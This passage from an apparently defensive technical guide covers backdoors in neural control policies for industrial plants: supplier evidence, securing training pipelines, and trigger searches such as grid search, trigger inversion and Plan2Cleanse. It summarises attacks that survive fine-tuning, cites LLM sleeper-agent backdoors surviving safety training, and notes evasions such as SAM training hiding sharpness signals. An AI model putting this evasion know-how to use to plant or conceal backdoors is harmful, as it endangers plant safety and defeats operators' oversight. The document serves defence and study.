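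Further fine-tuning had little effect. Another 500 passes over the data changed the robots' win rates by at most about 1 per cent, and the success rate in Surround levelled off at around 70 per cent over the last 25,000 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning strengthens the winning behaviour without erasing the losing one, because normal games seldom contain the trigger. The offline policies that Gong and colleagues fine-tuned recovered even less.

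An attacker can also plan for fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Users typically download one and fine-tune it on their own demonstrations. In these models, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less during fine-tuning than the parts that produce the movements. The researchers planted the backdoor only in the parts that barely change and used an everyday object, such as a blue mug, as the trigger.

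After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack success rate averaged 91.0 per cent in simulation and 79.8 per cent on a real arm, compared with 38.8 and 36.6 per cent for BadVLA, an earlier attack. On one group of simulated tabletop tasks, the rate for a simple BadNets-style attack was only 7.8 per cent after fine-tuning. The rate counts any failure at the task as a success for the attacker, provided the policy still works without the trigger, so it doesn't measure how often the arm made one chosen movement.

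Backdoors in language models can also survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which a backdoor that made a model write insecure code survived safety training by reinforcement learning. There seems to be no comparable result for process plant controllers.

Buyers can borrow one of the measurements that Zhou and colleagues used. For each layer i, they average the change in its Nᵢ weights:

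Dᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σ |w after fine-tuning − w before|.

A layer with a Dᵢ near zero still contains the supplier's weights, so fine-tuning is no evidence that the layer is clean. Engineers sometimes freeze most layers to save computing time, which makes Dᵢ exactly zero for those layers. A large Dᵢ doesn't prove that a layer is clean either, since about a third of BadVLA's effect outlasted ordinary fine-tuning.

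### What to ask the supplier for

The buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract. The table lists evidence worth asking for. Its entries are based on how the attacks work. There seems to be no published trial of buyers using this evidence to look for a planted backdoor.

| Evidence | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | A parallel network, undeclared inputs, differences from the developer's original | A backdoor learned into ordinary weights |
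| Training records | Undeclared simulators, datasets or supplied agents; rewards that don't match the specification | Anything the supplier left out or falsified |
| Rebuild from source | Changes to the weights after training | Poisoned data or components, because the rebuild uses them again |
| Replacement of components | Tampered buffers, world models and supplied agents | Backdoors from anything left in place, including the starting weights |
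| Independent retraining | All of the above | Triggers outside the states compared |

**Training records** should include the starting weights, the version of every library and copies of the policy saved at intervals. With these, the buyer can rerun a stretch of training and check whether it produces the next saved copy. If the supplier departed from the stated procedure in ten of 100 stretches, rerunning five at random has about a 42 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, while rerunning all 100 amounts to rebuilding the policy.

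A rebuild rarely reproduces the weights exactly, because of the same rounding errors that prevent exact replay in some simulators. The buyer needs more than one rebuild to judge whether the supplier's weights differ from a rebuild by more than two honest rebuilds differ from each other. A small edit to a few weights could go unnoticed within that variation but would be obvious if rebuilds were exact, so it is reasonable to ask the supplier to run the final stage of training with settings that make it repeatable, even if that is slower.

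Replacing a component is often easier than auditing it. A rollout buffer, for example, is simple enough that a programmer can write a new one from scratch. The buyer then trains several policies with each version and compares the policies. A supplied agent or world model takes more work to replace.

### Comparing with an independent policy

In independent retraining, the buyer trains a reference policy using their own code, a simulator that has passed its checks, and random starting weights. This can work even if the buyer can't train a policy as good as the supplier's. The reference policy only has to control the plant sensibly, so that a dangerous command from the supplier's policy stands out by comparison. The plant's existing hand-written controller may be good enough to serve as the reference.

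Comparing the tank levels that two policies produce works better than comparing their valve commands, which would produce many false alarms. On a slow plant, one policy may hold the valve at 45 per cent and another at 55, with little difference in the level for some time. From each test state, the engineer simulates ten minutes under each policy, keeping the inflow and temperature fixed. If a sensible policy holds the level within a few centimetres and the supplier's policy shuts the valve, the levels will end up about 60 centimetres apart.

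Twenty values for each of the four readings give 160,000 starting states, or 9.6 million ten-second steps for each policy, which is a small computation for a simple tank model. As in the grid test of the reward code, a narrow trigger can fall between the test values, and methods that search for a trigger directly may do better there. If a low level is part of the trigger, the backdoor will switch off as the tank fills. The levels may then differ only briefly, so the engineer should check the largest difference during the ten minutes as well as the final one.

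Some suppliers will refuse to provide more than a working policy. The operator could then run that policy on trusted site records, log its commands, and train a new network from random weights to copy them. If the records contain no triggered states, the new network has no examples of the backdoor to learn from. It also has no examples of good control in states that the records don't cover, so a conventional controller would again have to take over there. None of the studies above tests this approach, and a supplier's licence may forbid it.

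## Securing the training pipeline

An operator who trains a policy, or fine-tunes a supplier's, has to keep track of everything that goes into it. A check on a simulator, reward function or dataset applies only to the version checked, and somebody could swap the file afterwards. The operator therefore also needs controls across all inputs to ensure that training uses the versions that passed their checks.

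### What the official guidance covers

The most relevant guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from six other countries. It is for owners of operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with some of the same agencies, covers the data used to train and run AI systems. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well software producers protect their source code and their builds, the processes that turn source code into finished programs.

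| Guidance | Training data | Models | Simulators | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Keep it under the operator's control and know who can modify it | Make suppliers explain where their models come from | Only as a place to test | Nothing |
| NSA | Sign it, log every change, check it before every run | Ask the developer to certify that no known compromised data went in | Nothing | Only human feedback, as used to train chatbots |
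| NIST | Restrict access and keep proof of origin | Tampering by suppliers is an open problem | Nothing in its discussion of poisoning | Nothing in its discussion of poisoning |
| SLSA | No specific rules, though its definitions can cover any file | The same | The same | The same |

Rules for protecting training data leave a serious gap for learned controllers if they don't cover the simulator and the rewards, because an attacker can plant a backdoor through either one alone. In reinforcement learning, the simulator and the reward code produce the training data, so they need at least as much protection as a dataset. An operator can close the gap by applying the data rules to both.

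NIST also describes backdoor attacks as needing control of both the training data and the live inputs. That description is too narrow for a plant, where the upstream operator may be able to produce a trigger within their normal authority, so protecting the live sensors doesn't make up for a weak training pipeline.

### An inventory of every input

CISA tells owners to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. That list can be accurate and still omit the simulator, because the simulator trained the policy but isn't part of the delivered product. The operator needs a list of whatever could have changed what the policy learned. For the tank, it might start like this:

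| Input | Who can change it now | Owner | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank simulator | The supplier, with each release | Process engineer | Control engineer |
| Reward and cost code | Six programmers | Control engineer | Safety engineer |
| Plant records | Historian administrators | Plant data manager | Process engineer |
| Training library and the packages it uses | Volunteers outside the company | Software engineer | Security engineer |
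| Starting weights | The supplier | Control engineer | Security engineer |
| Training settings and random seed | Whoever starts the run | Software engineer | Control engineer |

The inventory shows where access is wider than anyone intended, though it doesn't remove any. The operator also needs it to know which files to sign and review.

### Named owners and a second approver

If six programmers can edit the reward code, one dishonest person or one stolen password is enough to change it. SLSA's highest level for source code requires two trusted people to review every change. Suppose each account has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one of the six is about 11 per cent, and the chance for at least two is about 0.6 per cent. These figures assume that the break-ins are independent, which is optimistic, since one phishing email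 can fool several colleagues.

Two-person approval does not protect against collusion or careless reviewers. It is also hard to apply to anything people can't read. A second engineer can check a 40-line reward function by reading it, but not 100,000 weights or 800,000 plant records. In those cases, the second person should approve the results of automated or statistical checks, such as the count of records by source, and ideally rerun one of the checks.

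### Signed and hashed files

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify. Together, hashes and signatures stop somebody from replacing a file unnoticed between its author and the training machine. The NSA recommends that the operator sign each dataset on arrival, that whoever changes it sign the new version, and that an append-only ledger record every change.

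One way to build such a ledger is to chain the hashes. With one batch of records a day, each day's hash also covers the previous day's:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, batch n),

where H is the hash function. If somebody changes one level reading from March, the hash for that day changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so somebody outside the data team should keep a copy of the latest hash.

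A signature proves where a file came from, but not that its contents can be trusted. In the Daze attack by Rathbun and colleagues, the developer would sign the tampered simulator, and an operator who signs a batch of plant records also signs any false readings already in it.

### Pinned and reproducible training runs

Pinning means fixing the exact version and hash of every package a run uses, so that the training machine rejects anything else. It would block a repeat of the torchtriton incident if the operator had first pinned the legitimate package, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious. Producers can also withdraw public packages without warning, as happened with Mimemagic (an example given in SLSA), so the operator should store a copy of each package.

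If the run is also reproducible, a second machine can repeat it and should produce identical weights. A mismatch then reveals tampering on one of the machines. NIST points out that randomness in machine learning makes this kind of verification hard, but a policy with four inputs is small enough to train on an ordinary processor with repeatable settings.

Rebuilding a controller on a second machine uses the same dataset and simulator, so the rebuilt controller will learn the same backdoor if either contains one. According to SLSA, the two machines must also be independent, since an attacker who finds a weakness in software they share can compromise both.

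The random seed needs protection too. NIST cites an attack on classifiers that manipulates the randomness in training. More simply, since a backdoor may take hold in only some training runs, somebody who can choose the seed could try different seeds in private and submit one that worked. A second machine repeating the run would reproduce the backdoor exactly, so the run would look genuine. The operator can prevent this by drawing the seed at random after two people have approved the inputs.

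### Isolated training machines

An isolated machine runs one training job at a time, has no internet connection and installs packages only from the operator's own store. This keeps out remote intruders and other users of the same computer. SLSA's highest build level similarly requires that runs can't influence one another and that no step of a build can reach the key that signs the result. If the operator's own server writes the record of how a policy was produced, it has to meet all of these requirements. Having a separate machine write and sign the record is safer.

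The SolarWinds attack shows why the build machine matters. According to SLSA, an attacker got into the platform that built the company's network management software and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed this behaviour, because the implant added it later. In a training pipeline, an implant could alter rewards in memory, as TrojanentRL's buffer does.

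SolarWinds is good evidence that attackers can reach a build machine, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to backdoor a controller from there. It also doesn't show that anyone has done so. The SolarWinds implant added instructions to an ordinary program, and those instructions ran as written. An implant on a training machine can only influence what the policy learns, so the policy might not learn the backdoor, or might perform worse in normal operation. The attacker would also need to know the plant well enough to choose a trigger and a harmful target action.

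Isolation doesn't protect against the machine's administrators or against anything malicious in the packages and files that people bring in with approval. A working draft from SLSA proposes levels for how a producer takes in third-party packages. At the lowest level, the producer records which packages came in. At the next, every package must come through a controlled route, including the packages that other packages depend on.

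### A one-way copy of the historian

CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems through one-way transfers and staging areas with audit logs, so that the AI system never has a standing connection into the plant. The main aim is to stop attackers from reaching the plant through the AI system. If the data goes into an archive that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, the same arrangement also protects the training data.

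If the historian's records are copied to an archive every hour, someone who gains write access to the historian can alter only the last hour's records before they are archived. Without an archive, someone who gains access in September can alter records from March. Hourly copying also means the attacker sees at most an hour of what followed each action before choosing which records to alter. On a tank whose level moves by centimetres a minute, an hour may still be enough to pick out useful records, so a shorter interval is better.

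Some changes to old records are legitimate, for instance when a technician finds that a transmitter was reading 2 centimetres high. The archive should store the correction as a new entry with a name and a reason, and keep the original. The operator can then periodically compare the archive with the historian. Any difference without a matching correction means somebody edited the historian after the copy.

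An archive can't correct data that was false when it arrived, such as readings from a tampered sensor. The proofs about protected records in data-driven control likewise apply only to records that had not been falsified before they were stored.

### Linking each policy to its inputs

For every policy, the operator keeps a signed record containing its hash, the hashes of the simulator, dataset, reward code, packages and starting weights, and the seed, settings, approvers and test results. The SLSA specification calls such a record provenance. At SLSA's lowest level, the record can be unsigned, and the specification describes it as trivial to forge. SLSA also requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, which is too weak here because an omitted dependency could be the poisoned one.

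If the plant's control system refuses any policy without a valid record, nobody can copy an unreviewed file onto it, but someone who controls the machine that signs the records can still get a bad policy through. The operator can also search the records to find every policy trained on a dataset that turns out to be false, including those that have shown no problems.

### Why each retraining is a new exposure

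A policy that never changes gives an attacker one training run to tamper with. A policy that retrains every quarter for five years gives an attacker 20. If each cycle has a 1 per cent chance of taking in a backdoor without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one over five years is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Nobody knows the true chance per cycle, but it adds up in the same way whatever its size.

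Attackers have exploited regular updates before. NIST describes campaigns against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. In each case, the attackers prepared their material after the system's release and relied on the system to keep learning from new data. NIST also cites research on detectors that monitor industrial control systems for attacks. Operators retrain these detectors as the plant's behavior drifts, and an attacker can feed in signals that resemble a corrupted sensor's output until the detector classifies them as normal.

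CISA nevertheless advises owners to keep updating their models with new plant data. This is sensible, since a policy that is never updated to account for a worn valve will control it badly. NSA asks owners to verify a model again each time new data go into it, which is feasible for quarterly updates. The building-cooling policy that retrained every day would have needed 365 reviews a year, so a plant on that schedule would have to rely on automatic checks.

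NSA also offers a rule of thumb that sudden, large changes in performance suggest an attack, while slow changes suggest ordinary drift. But a dormant backdoor doesn't affect performance, so reviews are still worthwhile when performance is steady.

Small additions can also escape a review that looks only at new data. Suppose the dataset has 50 honest records of a cold tank with a low level and a high inflow, and a contractor adds 20 false ones each quarter, about 0.003 per cent of that quarter's records. After three quarters, the contractor has supplied a majority of the records for that state, 60 out of 110. The count by source therefore has to cover the whole dataset every time.

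### One quarterly cycle

The tank produces one record every ten seconds, or 794,880 records over the 92 days from July to September. Retraining starts on 1 October and has five checkpoints. Work stops at each checkpoint until two people have signed.

| Checkpoint | What the two people check | What stops the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Close the data | The quarter's hash; the archive against the historian | A difference that no logged correction explains |
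| Review the inputs | Records by source; plant physics; the refitted digital twin against its frozen copy; any change to reward code or packages | An unexplained change |
| Train twice | A fresh seed; matching weights from two machines | Any mismatch |
| Test the result | Commands and tank levels against the current policy and an independent reference, including in rare states | An unexplained difference in behaviour |
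| Release | The signed record; a practice switch to the fallback controller | A failed switch |

Suppose the archive and the historian differ in 312 records, and 300 of the differences come from a recalibration of the level transmitter recorded in the maintenance log. The data are usable because the archive still has the original values of the other 12, but somebody edited those records in the historian without giving a reason. The team holds the training cycle until it knows who made the edits, because the same person may have had access to other inputs.

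Training starts from random weights or from weights that passed a full review, because starting from last quarter's policy would carry over any backdoor it contained. Both machines save their weights after every tenth of the run. If the first six copies match and the seventh doesn't, the fault occurred in the seventh tenth, and the team can repeat that part from the sixth copy.

The new policy passes and goes live in mid-October. On 20 November, an auditor discovers that the contractor falsified records during a test in May. Going back one version, to the July policy, isn't enough because that policy was also trained on the May data, according to the training records. The latest policy trained without that data is the one from April.

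The team first switches the tank to its conventional PI controller. CISA recommends having such a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control. The team then tests the April policy on the plant as it is in November. If the operator fitted a larger outlet valve in August, the April policy has never controlled the tank with that valve, and the tank should stay on the PI controller until a new policy is ready.

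CISA also advises owners to establish a known good state that they can restore from a backup. A backdoored policy can control well for months, so the team has to judge whether a version is known good by what went into it. The team also has to roll back the digital twin, which has been refitting itself to the May records, because a policy trained on it could learn the false behaviour again. The team therefore restores the twin from before May, excludes the contractor's records but keeps them as evidence, and refits the twin before retraining the policy.

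A rollback works only if the operator still has a version from before the tampering, and nobody can predict how long a backdoor will stay hidden. Keeping everything takes little storage for a small controller. A record of four readings and one command takes about 40 bytes, so ten years of the tank's data would fill about 1.3 gigabytes.

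## Searching a finished policy for a trigger

Records of how a policy was trained help only if they are complete and accurate. An operator who doubts them can search the finished policy by trying inputs that might set off a backdoor or by looking for signs of one in the weights.

### Why methods for image classifiers transfer poorly

Most search methods come from image classification. For each label a classifier can give, Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every image. If "speed limit" needs a patch of 10 pixels and every other label needs hundreds, somebody has probably planted a backdoor that produces "speed limit".

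This procedure doesn't fit the tank policy. The valve command is continuous, so there is no list of labels to go through. A single wrong command barely moves the level, whereas a wrong label is already a complete failure, so the search may have to follow the tank for many minutes before any harm shows up. The tester also can't check each command against a known correct one. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, point out that a policy has no absolutely correct action at every step. For example, a tank starting up after maintenance produces unusual readings and commands even when nothing is wrong.

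Neural Cleanse did badly even on policies whose actions form a list. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) used it to repair backdoored policies for Atari games. On Breakout, the repair lowered the policy's score from 16.3 to 6.5 with the trigger present and from 22.9 to 8.2 in normal play, so the repaired policy did worse in normal play than the backdoored one had done with the trigger. A policy repaired with BIRD, a 2023 method designed for reinforcement learning that removes the neurons most sensitive to a backdoor, scored 19.9 both with and without the trigger.

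### A grid search on a small controller

A small controller allows a simpler approach, which is to try nearly everything. Suppose the tank policy also reads the pressure in the outlet pipe and the level in the upstream unit, which makes six measurements. The engineer divides the range of each into 20 equal bands and tests the middle of every band, which gives

20⁶ = 64 million points.

A network with two layers of 64 units has about 4,700 weights, so evaluating the policy on the whole grid takes about 300 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. The engineer can again use the hand-written controller as the reference, and only needs to simulate the tank from the points where the policy's command differs most from the reference command.

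Each band of the grid covers 5 per cent of a measurement's range, or 15 centimetres for a level that runs from 0 to 3 metres. The grid hits any trigger at least as wide as a band. If a narrower trigger covers a fraction w of the range in each of k measurements and does not depend on the others, a randomly placed grid hits it with probability (w / 0.05)ᵏ.

| Width of the trigger in each measurement | Trigger uses 1 measurement | 3 measurements | 6 measurements |
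|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the range or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 2% | 40% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.006% |

Running the grid again after shifting it by a random amount gives another chance of hitting the trigger. If the trigger is 2 per cent wide in three measurements, 46 runs, or about 3 billion points in total, give a 95 per cent chance of a hit. A hit is also easy to notice, because 8,000 grid points land in the trigger in the same run.

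The weights limit what can hide between the points. Scale the readings and the command so that each runs from 0 to 1. With the usual activation functions, the command can't change faster than

L = ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₃‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which one layer's weights can stretch their input. No state lies further than 0.061 from a grid point. If L is 5, the command in any state is therefore within 31 points of valve opening of the command at the nearest grid point. A trigger that shuts a valve that should be 45 per cent open would still show as an error of at least 14 points there, provided the right command is about the same in both places. In practice this product is often far higher than the network's true steepness, and then it guarantees nothing. A buyer could ask the supplier to keep it low during training.

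A grid search assumes that the policy reacts only to the present readings. If it also receives the previous reading of each measurement, it has 12 inputs and the grid has about 4 × 10¹⁵ points. At a billion points a second, that would take 47 days. With the last ten readings of each measurement, the grid has about 10⁷⁸ points and no computer could finish it. A network with its own memory has few inputs, but the grid tests every point with the memory in the same starting state, so it never tests the state left by, for example, an inflow that rises and falls three times in an hour.

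A frequency sweep can test a PID loop's response to oscillating inputs, but it isn't enough for a neural network, whose response to a combination of frequencies doesn't follow from its response to each one. Checking the policy's commands on a grid of inputs also misses the backdoors that Wei and colleagues designed, which are triggered by a change in how the plant responds. The command may look reasonable at every grid point and still be wrong for a sluggish valve.

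### Reconstructing a trigger

With a few dozen inputs, a complete grid is out of reach and the search needs a direction. Trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion, looks for a small change to the input that pushes the policy to the same action in many different states. Vyas and colleagues write a trigger as

(1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ,

where s is the list of readings, Δ is a list of replacement values, m contains a 1 for each reading to replace and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. For a continuous action, the tester can look for the m and Δ that minimise

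spread of the commands over many recorded states + λ × (number of readings replaced).

Suppose the tank policy's commands range from 20 to 70 per cent over a sample of recorded states. If replacing only the temperature with 47.3 degrees brings them all to between 0 and 2 per cent, the tester has probably found a trigger. With six readings, there are only 63 possible sets of readings to replace, so the tester can try each one. With hundreds of readings or a camera image, the tester needs the policy's weights, because the search follows the gradient, which shows how the output changes with each input.

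Some reconstructed triggers are readings that should produce the same command in a clean policy. Any sensible policy will open the valve wide when the level is replaced with 2.95 metres, whatever the other readings are, so the tester still has to check whether the command makes sense. The method also weakens as the trigger uses more readings. If it uses all six, replacing them makes every state identical, so even a clean policy will give the same command every time.

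Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, rate trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a programme started by the US intelligence research agency IARPA to develop backdoor detectors. It outperformed other approaches mainly in the later rounds, as the models grew larger. Those rounds mostly used image, language and malware models, though, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt a technique from one field to another.

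SHINE, a 2024 method, reconstructs patch triggers in a control policy and retrains the policy to ignore them. Chen and colleagues ran its official code and exchanged several emails with its first author but could not reproduce the reported performance, so they used other methods for their comparison.

### Searching for harmful sequences

Reconstruction looks at one moment at a time. To find a trigger that unfolds over time, the search can play the part of the attacker. PolicyCleanse, which Guo, Li and colleagues published in 2023, is for two-player contests like those of *BACKDOORL*, where the opponent's behaviour is the trigger. It trains a second policy to act as the opponent and rewards it whenever the policy under test does badly. Chen and colleagues write the same goal as a search for the opponent's actions a₁ to a_T that maximise

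E[ −r₁ − γr₂ − γ²r₃ − … ],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the policy under test. After finding a harmful sequence, PolicyCleanse fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor, which requires access to the weights.

*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the second policy with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out sequences of moves in a simulator and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. For the tank, the moves would be the inflow that the upstream unit sends. The search runs like this:

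1. It starts from a chosen state of the tank, which forms the root of a tree.
2. It picks an inflow for the next step. With a set probability, it picks at random from the whole permitted range. Otherwise, it picks at random among the values closer to the most harmful inflow so far than to any other it has tried.
3. The policy responds, the simulator computes the next state, and the run continues for a set number of steps.
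4. The harm passes back up the tree. Each earlier move gets the value of the worst outcome that followed from it.
5. When the budget runs out, the tester replays the most harmful sequences and keeps those that cause the harm reliably.

The replay matters because a search that keeps only the worst outcomes will also keep some that happened by chance. The method needs a simulator and a way to score harm, but not the policy's weights or clean data.

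Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated races between walking robots and on a simulated mobile phone network. They sorted the network backdoors by how often the trigger activated them. The table gives the share of 500 searches, each limited to 1,000 episodes, that found at least one working trigger.

| Task | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
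| Race, two-legged robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The original PolicyCleanse paper reports about 80 per cent for the two-legged robots, but with 3,000 episodes. On the four-legged robots, random actions did as well as PolicyCleanse, so a tester should always run a random search for comparison. The last row is less alarming than it looks, because a backdoor that rarely responds to its trigger is less useful to the attacker.

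Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with different random seeds. If each search independently has a 73.5 per cent chance of finding the trigger, three searches have a 98 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Repeating the search helps only when it misses by chance. A search that varies only the inflow will never find a trigger that depends on temperature.

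They also ran the full search on clean policies and found no valid triggers. However, they accepted a sequence only if it reliably caused the malicious behaviour they knew to look for, such as a robot falling over. An operator doesn't know the target action and has to define harm more broadly, which makes false alarms more likely. If the upstream unit can send 0.03 cubic metres a second and the tank's outlet valve passes at most 0.02, the search will find that a high inflow overflows the tank, as it would under any policy. The operator can avoid this by also running each sequence with the hand-written controller and scoring only the harm the policy causes beyond what the controller does.

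The tank's slowness is a further problem. With the valve shut and an inflow of 0.01 cubic metres a second, the level takes 25 minutes, or 150 steps, to rise from 1.5 to 3 metres. A search that looks only a few steps ahead would cover a rise of a few centimetres. But slowness also reduces the number of sequences worth trying. If a rate limit allows a useful change of inflow only once every five minutes, 20 inflow settings give 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences in 25 minutes, and a computer can simulate them all. If the inflow can change every minute, there are about 3 × 10³² sequences, and the tester needs a guided search. Nobody appears to have tried a guided search on a process plant.

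### Signatures in the weights

A backdoor has to be stored somewhere in the weights, so a program might be able to detect it without running the policy. Several teams in TrojAI built such detectors in roughly the same way. They took a few hundred networks, some clean and some backdoored, and calculated summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They then trained an ordinary classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart. One team instead fitted a linear formula to the weights themselves, keeping the 1,000 most informative.

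Swapping two units in a layer along with their connections rearranges the table of weights without changing the policy's behaviour, and an attacker could do this on purpose. This complicates checks based on the weights, but summary figures such as the average aren't affected, and the linear method can sort the weights first.

NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the reinforcement-learning data as policies trained to cross the lava grids, with a known percentage poisoned. The rounds used the LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld tasks and triggers described earlier. NIST ran the submitted detectors on policies the teams had never seen. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

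| Detector | LavaWorld, July 2023 | Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary figures of the weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Linear formula, best of seven versions | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Best result by another method | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The teams had 238 example policies for the first task and 222 for the second. According to *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* (Majurski, 2023), the second round opened with a single example, and the organisers planned to release more in stages. The linear formula ranked the second set of policies well, but its probabilities were poor. Its cross-entropy, the average penalty for wrong probabilities, was 0.69, the same as a detector would get by answering "50 per cent" every time.

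High scores like these can mislead a buyer. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 might catch 85 per cent of backdoored policies and wrongly flag 10 per cent of clean ones. If 10 of every 1,000 policies on the market had a backdoor, screening 1,000 of them would raise about 107 alarms, of which 8 or 9 would be real. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, warns that scores describe performance on one dataset and don't show how good a detector is in general.

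The greater obstacle is that a buyer has one policy and no collection of labelled examples. An operator with a trusted simulator could train a hundred clean tank policies and a hundred backdoored ones, which is feasible for a small network. A detector trained on these would recognise the kinds of backdoor that the operator thought of, in networks trained the way the operator trains them. NIST has also published test policies for Colorful Memory, so developers can check whether their detectors work on a policy that has to remember what it saw.

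The universal trojan signatures method of Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) has the same limitation. It also trains a classifier on labelled clean and backdoored agents, but it takes its features from how the agent handles observations, and it needs clean data as well as the weights. Reese and colleagues therefore discuss it under trigger inversion rather than weight analysis.

Reese and colleagues explain that a network with far more weights than its task needs has room to spread a backdoor thinly, unlike one that uses all its capacity. In their tests, detection got worse as models grew, although they caution that other factors changed at the same time. This is a reason for buyers to ask for the smallest network that controls the plant well. A smaller network also makes a grid search faster.

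Even a correct alarm gives only a probability. It doesn't reveal the trigger or the target action, so the operator would still need to search through inputs to find out what the policy does.

### Sharpness during training

Training a policy for a long time can reduce its ability to learn anything new. Engineers counter this with plasticity interventions, such as capping the size of the weights or resetting units that have stopped responding. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested how these techniques affect backdoors. The study ran 14,664 cases on nine simulated control tasks, combining 47 backdoor designs with four known attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR). In half the cases the attacker poisoned training from the start, and in the other half the attacker took a trained policy and trained it further.

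Six of the seven interventions reduced the threat to varying degrees, but sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) made it worse. SAM steers training towards weights that can change slightly without hurting performance. When the attacker started from a trained policy, SAM raised the attack success rate on the robot tasks from 17.8 to 32.6 per cent and also improved normal performance.

*Angel or Demon* calls most of these techniques "a slight shield against attacks" in its lay summary. Capping the weights of an already trained policy reduced attack success by an average of 17 per cent, but it also reduced normal performance by 20 per cent. When the attacker poisoned training from the start, the interventions had little effect on attack success. Combining them with SAM was worse than using SAM alone, and the most harmful combination raised attack success on the robot tasks to 41.8 per cent.

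The study also suggests a warning sign. A network's sharpness is how much its training loss rises when somebody nudges the weights. A common measure is

max over small changes ε of [ loss(w + ε) − loss(w) ].

A network's sharpness is how much its loss rises under the worst small change to its weights. If that change raises one network's loss from 0.10 to 0.12 and another's from 0.10 to 0.60, the second is 25 times as sharp. A backdoor tends to make a network sharper because a few triggered steps with large rewards cause abrupt changes in a few weights. In the experiments, the gap between the highest and lowest sharpness was 635 per cent larger under attack than in ordinary training, and the same gap for the size of the weights was 99 per cent larger.

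An engineer could therefore plot sharpness during training and investigate sudden jumps. A buyer could do the same with the copies of the policy saved in a supplier's training records, using a few clean training runs as a baseline. Ma and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research, but they note that sharpness varies too much between tasks for a single alarm level to work, and that nobody yet knows what else makes it jump.

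Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) almost removes the sharpness that a backdoor causes, but it was also the only intervention tested that strengthened the backdoor. An attacker who trains with SAM would get a stronger backdoor and a flat plot, so low sharpness is no evidence that a policy is clean.

### Backdoors that no search can find

Cryptography limits what searches of this kind can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers, one of which concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the fine detail of the input contains a valid digital signature, and if it does, the attacker chooses the output. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no tester with realistic computing power can find an input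 on which the tampered and original models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe.

The other result covers a tester who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to some kinds of network in which the early weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the early weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, nobody can tell these weights from normally drawn ones in a reasonable time.

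Neither result appears to apply to the tank policy. Four readings from 12-bit sensors contain only 48 bits, too few to hold a common type of signature, which is 512 bits long. A tester can even try all of the roughly 280 trillion possible inputs, which would take 78 hours at a billion a second. The other result relies on problems that become hard only as the number of inputs grows, and with four inputs a tester could probably find the secret pattern by brute force. Control policies also usually train all their layers, unlike the networks in that result.

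Trying every input quickly becomes impractical as the policy's input grows. Six such readings have about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, which would take 150,000 years to try. A policy with memory could collect 512 bits from four readings in 11 steps, or under two minutes. Using those bits as a trigger would require write access to the policy's input, because the attacker would have to set every bit exactly and sensor noise would change some of them. Anyone who inspects the network's structure could also see the component that checks for the trigger. Exhaustive search is even less practical for a policy that reads camera images, since a single colour image of 96 by 96 pixels holds more than 200,000 bits.

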